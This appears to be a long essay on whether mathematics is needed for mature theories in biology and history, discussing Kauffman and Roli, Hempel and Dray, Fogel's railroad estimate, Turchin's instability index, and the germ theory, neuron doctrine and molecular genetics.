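The argument that no mathematical description could be complete comes mainly from Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and Andrea Roli, a computer scientist. In billiards, a physicist can state every position and speed the balls might have before the first shot. These possible states make up the phase space, and the laws of motion determine one path through it. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, argue that nobody can state a phase space for evolution in advance, because organisms keep finding new uses for what they already have. Feathers kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. The swim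 bladder, which helps a fish stay at one depth, probably evolved from a lung that had taken in some water. The ratio of air to water in that sac then began to affect the fish's survival, and a biologist would have needed a new variable to describe it.

Their main example is an engine block. It can power a car or serve as the chassis of a tractor. It can also hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinder bores or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody can list all its uses, partly because some will depend on things that don't exist yet. Nobody in 1265, they note, could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. The uses also have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. For example, we can't work out that a block can crack a coconut from knowing that it can hold down papers.

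Kauffman and Roli then turn to set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. Its axiom of extensionality states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. If we can't list the uses of an engine block or a screwdriver, we can't prove whether the two have the same uses. They conclude that the axiom fails and that uses don't form sets. Mathematicians can define numbers using sets, and equations need numbers, so in their view there can be no equations for how new uses arise. They argue that we can't assign probabilities either, because that requires a stated range of outcomes, and "we do not even know what can happen".

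### Sets that nobody can list

The claim about engine blocks is plausible, but the conclusion about set theory doesn't follow from it. Under the axiom of extensionality, two sets are the same if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can find out that they do. For example, no procedure can list all the computer programs that run forever, but those programs still form a set, and mathematicians prove theorems about it. A set's members also don't need to have a natural order or follow from one another.

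Kauffman and Roli consider the real numbers, which nobody can list either. They answer that we know the digits used to write real numbers, but have no names for uses that don't exist yet. But most real numbers have no finite description in any given language, and mathematicians can still do calculus. A better objection would be that "use" is vague. Until somebody decides whether cracking a coconut is a different use from cracking a pineapple, it is unclear what the members of the set of uses are. However, scientists routinely make such decisions, and they can also choose variables other than uses.

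Kauffman and Roli themselves state a phase space in advance when they calculate that there are 20²⁰⁰ (about 10²⁶⁰) possible proteins 200 amino acids long, far more than will ever exist. But nobody can state in advance what each protein would be good for in organisms that haven't evolved yet.

They also anticipate the reply that a complete physical description would include new functions. They answer that selection acts on whole organisms, so we have to explain the heart by what it does for the animal. This is a good reason for biologists to keep the concept of function, but the atoms in a heart are still in states that physicists could have described before hearts existed.

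### Gödel and Turing

Garte and colleagues call their central assertions "mathematical proofs and thus logically and necessarily true". Two years earlier, in *A third transition in science?*, Kauffman and Roli (2023) described the argument about uses as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration" and denied that it was parallel to Gödel's theorem. Kauffman co-wrote both papers, and the earlier description is the accurate one.

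Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could recognize, has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Garte and colleagues infer that any scientific description that uses mathematics must also be incomplete. But astronomers use arithmetic too, so the inference would apply to the orbit of Jupiter as much as to the evolution of fish, and it can't explain why mathematics has worked better in physics. The inference is also invalid, because a system can leave some statement about numbers undecided without leaving out anything about Jupiter.

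Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. To show that a biological question is undecidable in the same way, one has to show that a procedure for answering it would also solve Turing's problem. Garte and colleagues say that work by Marshall does this for measurement, perception and much else. But they also call the question of what counts as an apple an undecidable proposition, although answering it only requires choosing a definition.

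Garte and colleagues' most striking biological example is a flatworm whose head degenerates in water containing barium, which the worm doesn't meet in the wild. It then grows a new head that tolerates barium. Garte and colleagues see this as a choice that no algorithm could make. But they admit they can't prove that organisms really choose. An unexpected response also isn't evidence that no algorithm could have computed it.

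### A version that someone can prove

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) makes the idea precise. It treats a large-scale description as a way of sorting microscopic states into groups. Temperature, for instance, groups together all the arrangements of molecules that are equally hot. Palessandro asks whether scientists could write down in advance a vocabulary for every description they might need, and whether they could then work out which of its variables will ever matter.

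For a finite system that follows fixed rules, it is possible in principle to list every way of sorting its states into groups and to check every resulting variable. Three states can be grouped in 5 ways and ten states in 115,975. The number grows quickly but stays finite. Such a system must also repeat itself eventually, so a computer with enough time could check every variable. An infinite system can have more groupings than any list could hold, though Palessandro notes that most of them would have no physical meaning.

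Even when scientists already have the full vocabulary for describing a system, there may be no general procedure for identifying which details they need to predict it. Suppose a display shows a 0 or a 1, and there is an endless row of hidden digits. At each step, a mechanism either copies one hidden digit to the display or sets the display to 0. To predict the display, we need to know only the digits that the mechanism will copy. If it copies them in order, every digit will eventually matter. Suppose instead that it runs every possible computer program, alternating steps among them, and copies hidden digit n only when program n stops. Then digit n matters if and only if program n stops, and by Turing's theorem no procedure can determine this for every n.

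A system's rules can be completely known even though nobody can work out in advance all the variables that will matter. This is close to what Kauffman had in mind, and the engine block example didn't establish it. But Palessandro describes the system entirely with sets, so the result counts against the claim that set theory can't deal with such systems. The result also requires an infinite system, and *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* notes that any real biosphere is finite. For finite systems, Palessandro allows only practical impossibility, where the calculation would take more time, memory or energy than anyone has. That is probably true of evolution, but it is the argument from complexity again.

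### Useful mathematics without complete prediction

Sara Imari Walker, a physicist who studies the origin of life, is a sympathetic critic. She reviewed Kauffman's ideas enthusiastically in *The new physics needed to probe the origins of life* (2019). But in her 2024 book *Life as No One Knows It*, which Garte and colleagues quote, she denies that a theory has to go through every function of a screwdriver, because most of them "are irrelevant to the future of our biosphere". Garte and colleagues reply that she is right about most of them, but that this is the problem, because a Laplacian model has to predict every step. Such a model is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present.

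Their reply works only against a model meant to predict everything, which hardly any biologist is trying to build. Walker still needs a way to tell in advance which functions will be relevant. Palessandro shows that there may be no general method for this, though scientists can manage without one for most purposes.

In an online discussion of the paper by Garte and colleagues, one commenter called it a bit of a "motte-and-bailey" because they make the bold claim that mathematics is ineffective in biology, then retreat to the safe claim that nobody can predict the exact future of living things, which is also true of the weather. The commenter added that the paper cites no population geneticists, and that biologists can predict probabilities where they can't predict outcomes. An author replied that weather at least follows deterministic rules, whereas organisms make real choices, but Garte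 and colleagues admit in the paper that they can't prove organisms make such choices.

Kauffman and Roli offer a better reply when they argue that there can be no probabilities without a known range of outcomes. This seems right about which organs will exist in 400 million years. But geneticists can calculate how fast a variant is likely to spread if its carriers leave one per cent more offspring, without knowing whether it improves the liver or the feathers, because the possible outcomes are just numbers of copies. Kauffman and Roli also accept that ecologists can use equations over periods in which species don't change in relevant ways. When something really new appears, scientists can revise the model. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* distinguishes novelty within a model from novelty that changes the model or the concepts behind it, and Kauffman and Roli's argument is no reason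 to stop modelling the first kind.

People who make this argument still use mathematics. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* repeats that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce the evolution of the biosphere, but also presents a testable theory in which life emerges through a phase transition in a network of chemical reactions, somewhat as water freezes. Garte and colleagues suggest replacing equations with inequalities, such as A > 1 for the growth rate that a population of cells needs to survive. But inequalities relate numbers, so if new adaptations ruled out numbers, they would rule out inequalities too.

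### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Garte and colleagues concede that computation has nearly solved one famous problem in biology, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can do, and scientists had hoped for decades to calculate that shape. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a neural network, on structures that laboratories had already worked out. The program also draws data from evolutionary history by comparing the sequences of related proteins from many species, because positions that tend to change together in evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom.

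Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, call such programs oracles, because they predict accurately without providing a theory that anyone can understand. Kaiser and colleagues count a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. Epidemiologists can see at once from the measles equation that a lower β means a slower outbreak, but nobody can recognize consequences in this way from the millions of numbers in AlphaFold 2's network. The paper also cites the biochemist Alan Fersht, who observes that predicting a protein's structure is a different challenge from working out the pathway by which it folds.

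AlphaFold 2 is therefore a counterexample to the idea that mathematics is useless wherever there are no compact laws. It may not count as formalization, though, because the program is mathematical throughout but doesn't state a theory of folding that people could study and reason with apart from proteins. It is better described as a formal prediction rule. It also largely fails Kuhn's condition that a mature science should have a theory that justifies its techniques of prediction and explains why their success is limited. In 2011 Krakauer and colleagues imagined a future in which biologists could predict and control the living world "but for reasons unknown", and much of that has happened for protein structures.

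This creates a practical problem. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of readable mathematics in medicine, argues that researchers need to be able to read a method to recognize when its predictions are wrong. AlphaFold 2 gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps, but it doesn't explain the score. Kaiser and colleagues hope for AI systems that produce mathematical theories instead of bare predictions. Scientists could then test the theories without understanding the systems that produced them, just as physicists tested relativity without knowing how Einstein's brain worked.

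## Whether the study of history needs laws or models

Most historians use hardly any mathematics, unlike biologists, who use plenty and argue about its limits. Philosophers and social scientists have urged historians for decades to be more formal. In the best-known of these appeals, *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), the German-born philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that historians already rely on general laws without stating them, and that their explanations are incomplete until somebody states and tests those laws, though he didn't ask for equations.

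### Hempel's argument

Hempel thought that every scientific explanation has the same form, which *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) quotes in full. Some statements report that certain events occurred. Others are universal hypotheses, well confirmed by evidence. From the two together, it must follow logically that the event to be explained occurred:

C₁, C₂, … Cₙ occurred.
Whenever events of these kinds occur, an event of kind E follows.
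Therefore E occurred.

This is formalization without mathematics.

Hempel's own example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The car was in the street with its radiator full of water and the lid screwed on, and the temperature fell from 39°F to 25°F. Water freezes below 32°F, and its pressure rises if it can't expand. Given the strength of the radiator, it had to crack. The laws in this explanation are about water in general, not cracking radiators, and people had already tested them in many other cases.

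Hempel admitted that history books rarely contain complete explanations based on general laws. He said historians often offer only an "explanation sketch" that further research has to fill in. The laws needn't be specific to history, because historians can borrow them from psychology, economics or physics. Hempel gave the example of farmers who left the Dust Bowl for California because of drought and sandstorms. That explanation, he said, relies on the unstated law that populations tend to migrate to regions with better living conditions.

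The argument has some force. If a historian says that the drought made the farmers leave, but denies that a similar drought would make similar farmers leave in similar circumstances, it is hard to see what she means by "made".

### The law behind Louis XIV's unpopularity

The philosopher William Dray tested Hempel's claim in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, a chapter of his 1957 book *Laws and Explanation in History*. His example was the statement that Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies that harmed France. The obvious law behind it is this:

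Rulers who pursue policies that harm their subjects' interests become unpopular.

As it stands, the law is false. Napoleon's wars killed hundreds of thousands of French soldiers, yet crowds cheered him when he returned from Elba in 1815. A historian can point this out without taking back anything she said about Louis.

One way to save a historical law from exceptions is to make it vaguer. "Rulers who displease their subjects become unpopular" has no exceptions, but only because it rules out almost nothing. Another way is to add "usually". Dray objected that the law would then fit equally well if Louis XIV had died popular, so it can't explain why he died unpopular.

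The remaining way to repair the law is to add detail. The philosopher can specify that the harmful policies were foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and an expensive court, that people blamed the king himself for them, and that he didn't placate his subjects with food and entertainment. Each time the historian thinks of an exception, the philosopher can add another condition. By the time no exceptions are left, the law may apply only to Louis, and then the only evidence for it is the case it was meant to explain. Dray concluded that such a statement isn't an empirical law. These exact circumstances won't recur, and the statement only records that the historian would reason the same way if they did.

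Dray dismissed "usually" too quickly. Doctors can justifiably attribute lung cancers to smoking, although most smokers never get the disease, because they know how much more common it is among smokers. Hempel later treated statistical explanations as a separate kind in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). But doctors have counted cases, whereas nobody has comparable figures for the popularity of kings, and it isn't obvious which kings to count.

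A defender of Hempel can also say that an explanation may combine several laws, as the radiator explanation did. A historian could likewise divide the French Revolution into the meeting of the Estates General, the Tennis Court Oath, the trial of the king and so on, and explain each part separately. But each part would still need a law, and a law about when deputies locked out of their hall will swear an oath in a tennis court is no easier to find than a law of revolutions.

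Dray's best point is that a historian of the French Revolution usually wants to know why it took a course unlike other revolutions, and a law of revolutions could explain only what they have in common. An astronomer, by contrast, explains an eclipse as one among many.

### Explaining without laws

Dray proposed that historians often explain an action by showing that it made sense. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) compares Dray's version of such an explanation with Hempel's. In Dray's version, the agent was in a certain situation, the thing to do in that situation was x, and so the agent did x. Hempel added that the agent was rational and that any rational agent in that situation would probably do x. He was right that Dray's version has a gap, because people often fail to do the sensible thing. But a historian loses little by leaving out Hempel's law, because it is close to a definition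 of "rational". We wouldn't call somebody rational who regularly failed to do the thing to do.

Michael Scriven, another philosopher, separated an explanation from its justification. On his account, "the farmers left because of the drought" is a complete explanation, and general knowledge is needed only if somebody challenges it. Even then, truisms about what normally happens are enough, and these allow for exceptions. *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961) answered that this distinction, so far as anyone can draw it, is no objection to Hempel's model, because Hempel had described the logic of explanation and not the way people talk. More recently, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to save the model by admitting laws about what normally happens. Schumann (2019) argues in *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel's Model of Historical Explanation?* that this attempt fails, and that Schurz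 was wrong to count Dray as relying on such laws.

Scriven also described how historians find a cause without testing a law, and the doctoral dissertation *On the Confirmation of Explanation in History* (1980) takes up his account. Historians begin with a list of possible causes and look for evidence that picks out one of them. Suppose a medieval granary burned down. Lightning, a careless servant and a grudge are all possible, but the local chronicle mentions no storm and the court rolls record a confession. The historian needs to know what sorts of things start fires, but she doesn't need a law of granary fires. Her conclusion does depend on how good her list of possible causes is.

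The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote a history of the debate, saw two concepts of explanation in it: Hempel's, in which explaining something means deriving it, and Scriven's, in which it means identifying the cause. Derivation works best where one regularity follows from a broader one, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's. Historians mostly explain single events, so they understandably find Scriven's concept more natural.

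Historians usually present a chain of such causes as a narrative. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto gave narrative a simple form in which something is in one state, something happens to it, and then it is in another state. The middle part explains the change. In Louis's case, war broke out in 1701 over the Spanish succession and drained the treasury. The winter of 1709 ruined the harvest. In 1710, while people were still hungry, the crown introduced a tax of a tenth on incomes to pay for the war. Louis died in 1715, and crowds jeered at his funeral procession. A reader can judge each step without a law that covers the whole sequence.

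Danto accepted that the reader still relies on general knowledge, for example that hungry people resent new taxes. A more serious worry is that a novel can have the same structure. To count as history, the narrative needs evidence for each event and each link, and the links are the weak part. The tax certainly followed the famine, but a smooth story can make the tax seem more important than the persecution of Protestants without giving any reason to think so.

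Some social scientists have looked for explanations that are more general than the story of a single event but less general than a law. Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly denied that there are laws of revolution or civil unrest, but found mechanisms that recur, such as competition between groups that pushes them to become more radical. They traced this mechanism in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, where it combined with other mechanisms and led to different results. *Hempel after 70 years* favours this approach and reports that scholars now generally reject Hempel's model for history. That rejection seems right about universal laws, but it doesn't show that historians can do without numbers.

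### Fogel's railroads

Historians who avoid laws still make claims about how much a cause mattered. Around 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow called railroads "decisive" in the growth of the American economy, and few people disagreed. Railroads had outcompeted canals and carried an enormous share of the nation's freight. Robert Fogel, then a young economist, saw that these facts proved very little. Shippers would have switched to railroads even if they were only slightly cheaper than canals, and in that case the country would have lost almost nothing without them.

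Fogel asked how much more Americans would have paid in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes the calculation as

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity shipped now

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

The saving from railroads depends on what would have replaced them. If the only alternative had been horse-drawn wagons, it would have been more than a third of national income. But much of the country had canals and rivers, and Fogel put the saving on farm produce shipped between regions at about one per cent. Shipments within regions were harder to estimate. Wagons were so expensive that farming would have paid only within about 40 miles of a waterway, and National Review reports that 76 per cent of the farmland of 1890 lay inside that distance.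 Fogel then checked routes and gradients on detailed maps and found 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all, that would have been worth digging. With adjustments like these, the saving within regions could fall to 0.8 per cent of national product. He extended the result roughly to all other freight, leaving out passengers, and even without the adjustments the total came to at most 4.7 per cent.

Critics attacked nearly every assumption Fogel made. He used prices where he needed costs, and he assumed that canals could carry far more traffic without becoming more or less expensive. He also assumed that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. They would have shipped less, so he overestimated the saving, and he later agreed that a more realistic assumption would cut the agricultural saving by 28 per cent. This error doesn't weaken his argument that railroads weren't indispensable,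 because that argument needs only an upper limit on the saving.

The economist Paul David's objection is more serious because it suggests that Fogel's estimate may be too low. Cheap transport lets factories and shops grow, and some of them find that their costs per item fall as they do. David thought that this might make the true benefit ten times as large, though he named no industry where it happened. Leunig offers a plausible example, the mail-order company Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could hardly have delivered by canal. Leunig adds that Fogel's method can't account for how railroads changed the structure of the economy, such as the move from farms to factories. So the 4.7 per cent is an upper limit only on the direct saving on freight.

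Still, Fogel made a vague claim precise enough to be proved wrong. Testing whether the railroads were "decisive" required putting a value on them, just as testing "too few" required a number in the measles example. Nobody had done this for the railroads before the 1960s. His theory came from economics, as Hempel had said it might, and contained no law of history.

### Turchin's models and the 2010 forecast

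Peter Turchin, who began as an ecologist modelling animal populations, wants general theories of history itself. He works with structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed to explain revolutions. In words, the theory is that states become unstable when ordinary people get poorer, too many people compete for elite positions, and the government runs out of money and trust. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine these pressures into one index:

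Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, the masses' potential to mobilize, is (1/w) × the urban share of the population × the share aged 20 to 29, where w is the typical wage divided by GDP per person. EMP, the same potential among elites, is e / (s × ε), where e is the elite's share of the population, s is the number of government jobs per person, and ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person. SFD, the state's fiscal distress, is government debt as a share of GDP multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

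If w falls by a fifth and debt grows by half relative to GDP, the index rises by a factor of 1.25 × 1.5, so it nearly doubles. It would rise much less if the three pressures were added instead of multiplied, and the verbal theory doesn't specify which operation to use.

The American model also calculates the size of the elite from the relative wage, w, instead of using a direct count. The elite grows whenever w is below a certain level, because employers keep more of what workers produce and more people can rise into the elite. Elites divide the surplus among themselves, so a larger e also means a smaller ε. With wages held fixed, doubling the elite quadruples EMP. Much of the model's result therefore depends on a single data series, the relative wage.

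In February 2010 Turchin predicted in a letter to *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev checked this against a database, counting riots and anti-government demonstrations of about 100 people or more. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. The data ended in 2018, before the George Floyd protests and the storming of the Capitol. Turchin and Korotayev call the forecast accurate, and Fortune (2024) found it "hard to disagree".

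The predicted direction was right, and it wasn't an easy guess, because unrest had been falling for decades and extending that trend would have given the wrong answer. But this is weak evidence for the model. The letter gave no numbers, and the details of the American model weren't published until 2013. According to The Conclave, the letter also pointed to waves of disruption that recur every 50 years, which the index leaves out, so unrest around 2020 would have confirmed either idea. Unrest also rose at about the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had a full model. Perhaps the same pressures had built up in all five countries, but a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis would look the same in these data.

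Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, that researchers have studied in detail with the theory. Finding pressure before each crisis isn't enough to show that pressure predicts crises, because it may also have risen in places where nothing happened. Goldstone, reviewing Turchin's book *End Times*, reports more usefully that some kind of violent breakdown followed in 75 per cent of the past cases that showed the pattern. To know how much the pattern helps predict breakdown, one would also need the rate of breakdown in societies that didn't show it.

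Other reviewers object to the concepts. A reviewer in Compact complains that it is unclear who counts as elite, and Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the thesis confused and false. This is close to Dray's dilemma, because a loose definition of "elite" lets the theory fit nearly any crisis. Turchin and Korotayev also say that each country needs a model tailored to its institutions, which sounds like the law that describes only Louis XIV. But a tailored model has one advantage over that law, because it makes claims about other years in the same country that can turn out false.

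Recent studies have begun to use this advantage. *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) uses data on present-day Polish elites instead of simulating them, and finds little sign of coming unrest. A low reading is valuable because a theory that always predicts trouble will eventually be right. The simulated version, run on partial historical data, matched the fall of communism well. In the 2026 issue of *Cliodynamics*, *Beyond Circumstances* applies a similar index to France from 1950 to 2023 and attributes recent unrest to strain that had built up over decades. *A Compartmental Model of Political Dissent*, in the same issue, treats the French Revolution much like the measles outbreak, with dissent spreading like a virus among civilians and soldiers. It estimates that the old regime was collapsing once dissenting civilians outnumbered loyal members of the security forces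 by about five to one.

Turchin added an analysis of Chile in November 2026. His team has also tried using language models to list uprisings and coups in past states. Reddish (2026) discusses this effort in *The Feverish Library*, under the subtitle "how (not) to do history with LLMs". The public argument has moved to France. In *Work on Political Instability*, Turchin lists coverage that includes an October 2026 editorial in *Le Point* that used his theory to explain violence in Paris, and an article in *Le Monde* ten days later that reported sociologists' objections.

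### What historians took from the models

Because of Fogel, economic historians now expect anyone who calls an invention essential to say what people would have done without it, and they have repeated his calculation for other countries and technologies. Leunig thinks this explicitness is the most appealing feature of such work. Such work has lost influence among other historians. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, writes that quantitative work was more popular among historians a couple of generations ago, and that social scientists have since taken over much of it.

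Turchin has had far more effect on newspapers than on historians. Scheidel, an ancient historian who sympathizes with him, checked the 20 most recent citations of *Secular Cycles*, one of Turchin's main historical books, and found that none was in a work of conventional history. As a journal editor, Scheidel had commissioned a survey of this research for ancient historians. It has been cited 16 times since 2018, and at least nine of those citations were by its own authors or Turchin's circle, or appeared in Turchin's journal.

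These figures don't show that historians can do without the models. Scheidel complains that historians haven't looked at them, and that they accept "we don't do this" as a reason. Historians who have never tried the mathematics can't tell us whether narrative history has already reached its final form without it.

For explanations of single events, Dray's argument is a better reason to think that narrative is final. Turning the story of Louis's last years into a deduction adds a law that is false, empty or about Louis alone, which does not help the historian defend her account. But if she also says that the wars mattered more than the persecution, or that France could not have paid for the wars without the new tax, she is making a claim about amounts. Fogel showed that a whole profession can be confident about such a claim without measuring anything.

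Historians have not agreed on a verbal explanation of why revolutions recur, so they have no settled account that could be final. Turchin's index might become the formal explanation, but it would need to pass more tests like the Polish one, with the numbers published in advance.

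## Theories that matured in words and diagrams

Biologists and geologists, unlike historians of revolutions, have theories that their whole fields accept and that spread through words, drawings and maps. The germ theory of disease, the neuron doctrine, molecular genetics and plate tectonics are often cited as examples. To judge whether any of them is informally final, we need to know what its core claim was, what persuaded people and when, and whether later mathematics restated that claim or added a separate theory. Because all four are famous successes, they can show that a field can mature without mathematics, but not how often that happens.

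### Germ theory

The core of germ theory is that particular microbes cause particular infectious diseases, by multiplying in one body and passing to another. In the middle of the nineteenth century many doctors blamed bad air instead. Others thought microbes arose by themselves in decaying matter. Louis Pasteur argued against spontaneous generation by boiling broth in flasks with long bent necks. Air could get in but dust settled in the bend, and the broth stayed clear until he broke off the neck. In 1881 he vaccinated about half of some fifty sheep against anthrax, then injected all of them with virulent bacilli. Within days nearly all the unvaccinated sheep were dead and nearly all the others were well, a difference that was clear without a statistical test.

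The German doctor Robert Koch presented the most persuasive single piece of evidence in a lecture in Berlin in March 1882. The printed version, *The Aetiology of Tuberculosis*, gave one striking statistic, that one person in seven died of the disease, but the main evidence was something people could see. Koch had found a way to stain diseased tissue brown and the thin, rod-shaped bacilli in it blue. There were many bacilli where the disease was advancing and few where it had stopped. He also grew the bacilli outside the body until nothing else from the sick animal remained, then injected them into healthy animals, which developed tuberculosis. According to PBS's *Robert Koch announces his discovery of the cause of tuberculosis*, Paul Ehrlich, a doctor in the audience, rushed to his laboratory and spent the night working on a new stain.

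By about 1900 few doctors still rejected germ theory. One of the last, Max von Pettenkofer, had drunk a culture of cholera bacteria in 1892 and suffered little more than diarrhoea. His mild illness was good evidence that a microbe can be necessary for a disease without being sufficient, and bacteriologists could accept this without giving up the theory's central claim. In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium he suspected of causing stomach ulcers, and his stomach became inflamed. He and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for linking the bacterium to ulcers.

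Koch's postulates are the closest thing germ theory has to a formal statement. To prove that a microbe causes a disease, a researcher must isolate it from diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and produce the disease by putting it into a healthy animal. The postulates apply to any microbe, so someone can reason with them without knowing which disease is in question. According to an online bibliography's entry on *Die Aetiologie der Tuberkulose*, Koch stated the postulates in his 1882 lecture. However, Gradmann (2008), in *Common sense, proper training and sound reasoning*, says that Koch never laid down such rules and that his colleague Friedrich Löffler did so in 1884. Koch certainly argued this way about tuberculosis, but for other diseases he sometimes did without a pure culture or an animal experiment.

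The postulates needed far more revision than the theory did. Researchers once thought streptococci caused polio, because they regularly found the bacteria in patients, could grow them, and could use them to produce a kind of paralysis in animals. The real cause is a virus, which can't grow in a pure culture because it multiplies only inside living cells. In 1937 the virologist Thomas Rivers blamed such mistakes on "blind faith" in the postulates. He still wanted proof that a virus causes a disease rather than merely accompanying it, but left the method to the researcher's judgment. Evans (1976), in *Causation and Disease*, proposed guidelines that also cover chronic diseases and stressed the role of the patient's own response. Stanley Falkow adapted the postulates to genes by disabling a suspect gene in a bacterium to see whether the bacterium still causes disease. Gradmann quotes two researchers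 who complained in 1996 that people had applied the postulates with "a mathematical zeal that is not warranted in the biological world".

The interventionist perspective that Ross and Woodward (2016) take in *Koch's postulates* gives this reasoning a more general form. It treats a cause as something one could change in order to change its effect. Interventionism has a mathematical version that uses graphs and probabilities, but bacteriologists had been changing one thing at a time in their experiments for a century without using it.

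Germ theory deserves to be called "informally final". The equations for epidemics, which came in the twentieth century, predict how many people will catch a disease, assuming that microbes spread it. Koch recommended disinfecting patients' sputum, clothes and beds, which requires no calculation.

### The neuron doctrine

In the early 1880s many anatomists believed that the fibres of nerve cells merged into one continuous net. According to the neuron doctrine, the nervous system consists of separate cells that pass signals to one another where they meet.

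Both sides relied on the same stain. In 1873 Camillo Golgi discovered a silver treatment that blackens only a few cells in a slice of brain, but colours those almost completely. Golgi thought he saw a net of fibres, but Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who used the stain from 1888, saw fibres that ended freely beside other cells. Cajal worked on the brains of very young birds and mammals, in which few fibres yet have the fatty sheath that keeps the silver out. Wilhelm His had also seen fibres growing out of single cells in embryos, and August Forel had found that when he injured a nerve cell, the decay stopped at that cell's boundary. Wilhelm Waldeyer summed up the evidence in 1891 and named the neuron.

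Most anatomists soon agreed with Cajal, but Golgi didn't. When the two shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi used his lecture to attack the neuron doctrine. He could still dispute it because nobody could see the gap between two neurons through a light microscope. Electron microscopes revealed the gap in the 1950s. It is about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide.

Cajal went beyond observation to a theory of which way signals travel. In the eye and the nose, he knew where signals must start. The branching fibres called dendrites pointed toward that source, and the long axon pointed toward the brain. He concluded that signals generally enter a neuron through its dendrites and leave through its axon. He could then draw arrows on a picture of any part of the brain to trace the route of a signal that nobody had yet measured. His drawings are formalization in the broad sense, but they contain no mathematics.

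The doctrine has exceptions. Some neurons pass electric current directly through tiny channels that join them, and in 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly is continuous, much as Golgi had imagined for all animals. Biologists found these exceptions with electrodes and microscopes and could explain each one in a sentence.

The best-known mathematics of the nervous system came after the neuron doctrine and addresses other questions. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952 describe how an impulse travels along one fibre, and would work just as well if fibres merged at their ends. Network models, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced in 1943, assume that neurons are separate. For animals like us, the neuron doctrine is settled in its informal form, at least as clearly as germ theory is.

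### Molecular genetics

James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA consists of two chains wound around each other, with the base A always opposite T and G always opposite C. By this rule, the partner of AGGTC must be TCCAG, so a cell can copy its DNA by separating the chains and building a new partner for each. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested this by growing bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen and then moving them to the ordinary form. After one round of copying, all the DNA was of intermediate weight. After two, half was intermediate and half was light, as expected if every new molecule keeps one old chain.

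How the order of bases determines what a cell makes was much less clear. In *On Protein Synthesis*, a 1957 lecture published the next year, Crick proposed two principles, though he called the direct evidence for them "negligible". One, the sequence hypothesis, was that the order of bases in a piece of DNA or RNA is a code for the order of amino acids in a protein. The best evidence came from the tobacco mosaic virus. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat had combined the RNA of one strain with the protein of another and infected plants with the hybrid. The new viruses had the protein of the strain that supplied the RNA.

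Crick treated a protein as a string of units drawn from a standard set of twenty, and assumed that the string folds itself up. In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) explains that these simplifications temporarily turned a three-dimensional problem into a one-dimensional one. AlphaFold 2 later handled the folding problem he had set aside, using an enormous amount of computation.

His other principle, the central dogma, is widely misquoted. By "information" Crick meant the exact order of the units in a chain. With three kinds of chain there are nine possible transfers, and in the late 1950s he and his colleagues sorted them like this:

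Accepted: DNA → DNA, DNA → RNA, RNA → protein, RNA → RNA
Possible, but without evidence: RNA → DNA, DNA → protein
Excluded: protein → protein, protein → RNA, protein → DNA

The central dogma is only that information can't get out of a protein once it has got in. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, traces the usual version, "DNA → RNA → protein", to popularizers including Watson, who put it in a textbook in 1965. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which contradicted this version, and *Nature* ran an article headed "Central dogma reversed". Crick replied that he had never excluded that transfer. He added that a single present-day cell that could transfer information out of a protein would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology".

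A claim in words can therefore be precise enough to be at serious risk of being refuted. Prions, the infectious proteins behind scrapie, don't violate Crick's central dogma because, as Cobb points out, they change the shape of other proteins and not the order of their amino acids. A harder case comes from bacteria that build short antibiotics on giant enzymes, where the order of the enzyme's parts fixes the order of the antibiotic's units. This doesn't violate the dogma either, because Crick meant copying one chain into another unit by unit, which these enzymes don't do. Why Evolution Is True's *Cobb on Crick the central dogma* (2024) reports that nobody has yet found a violation in nature.

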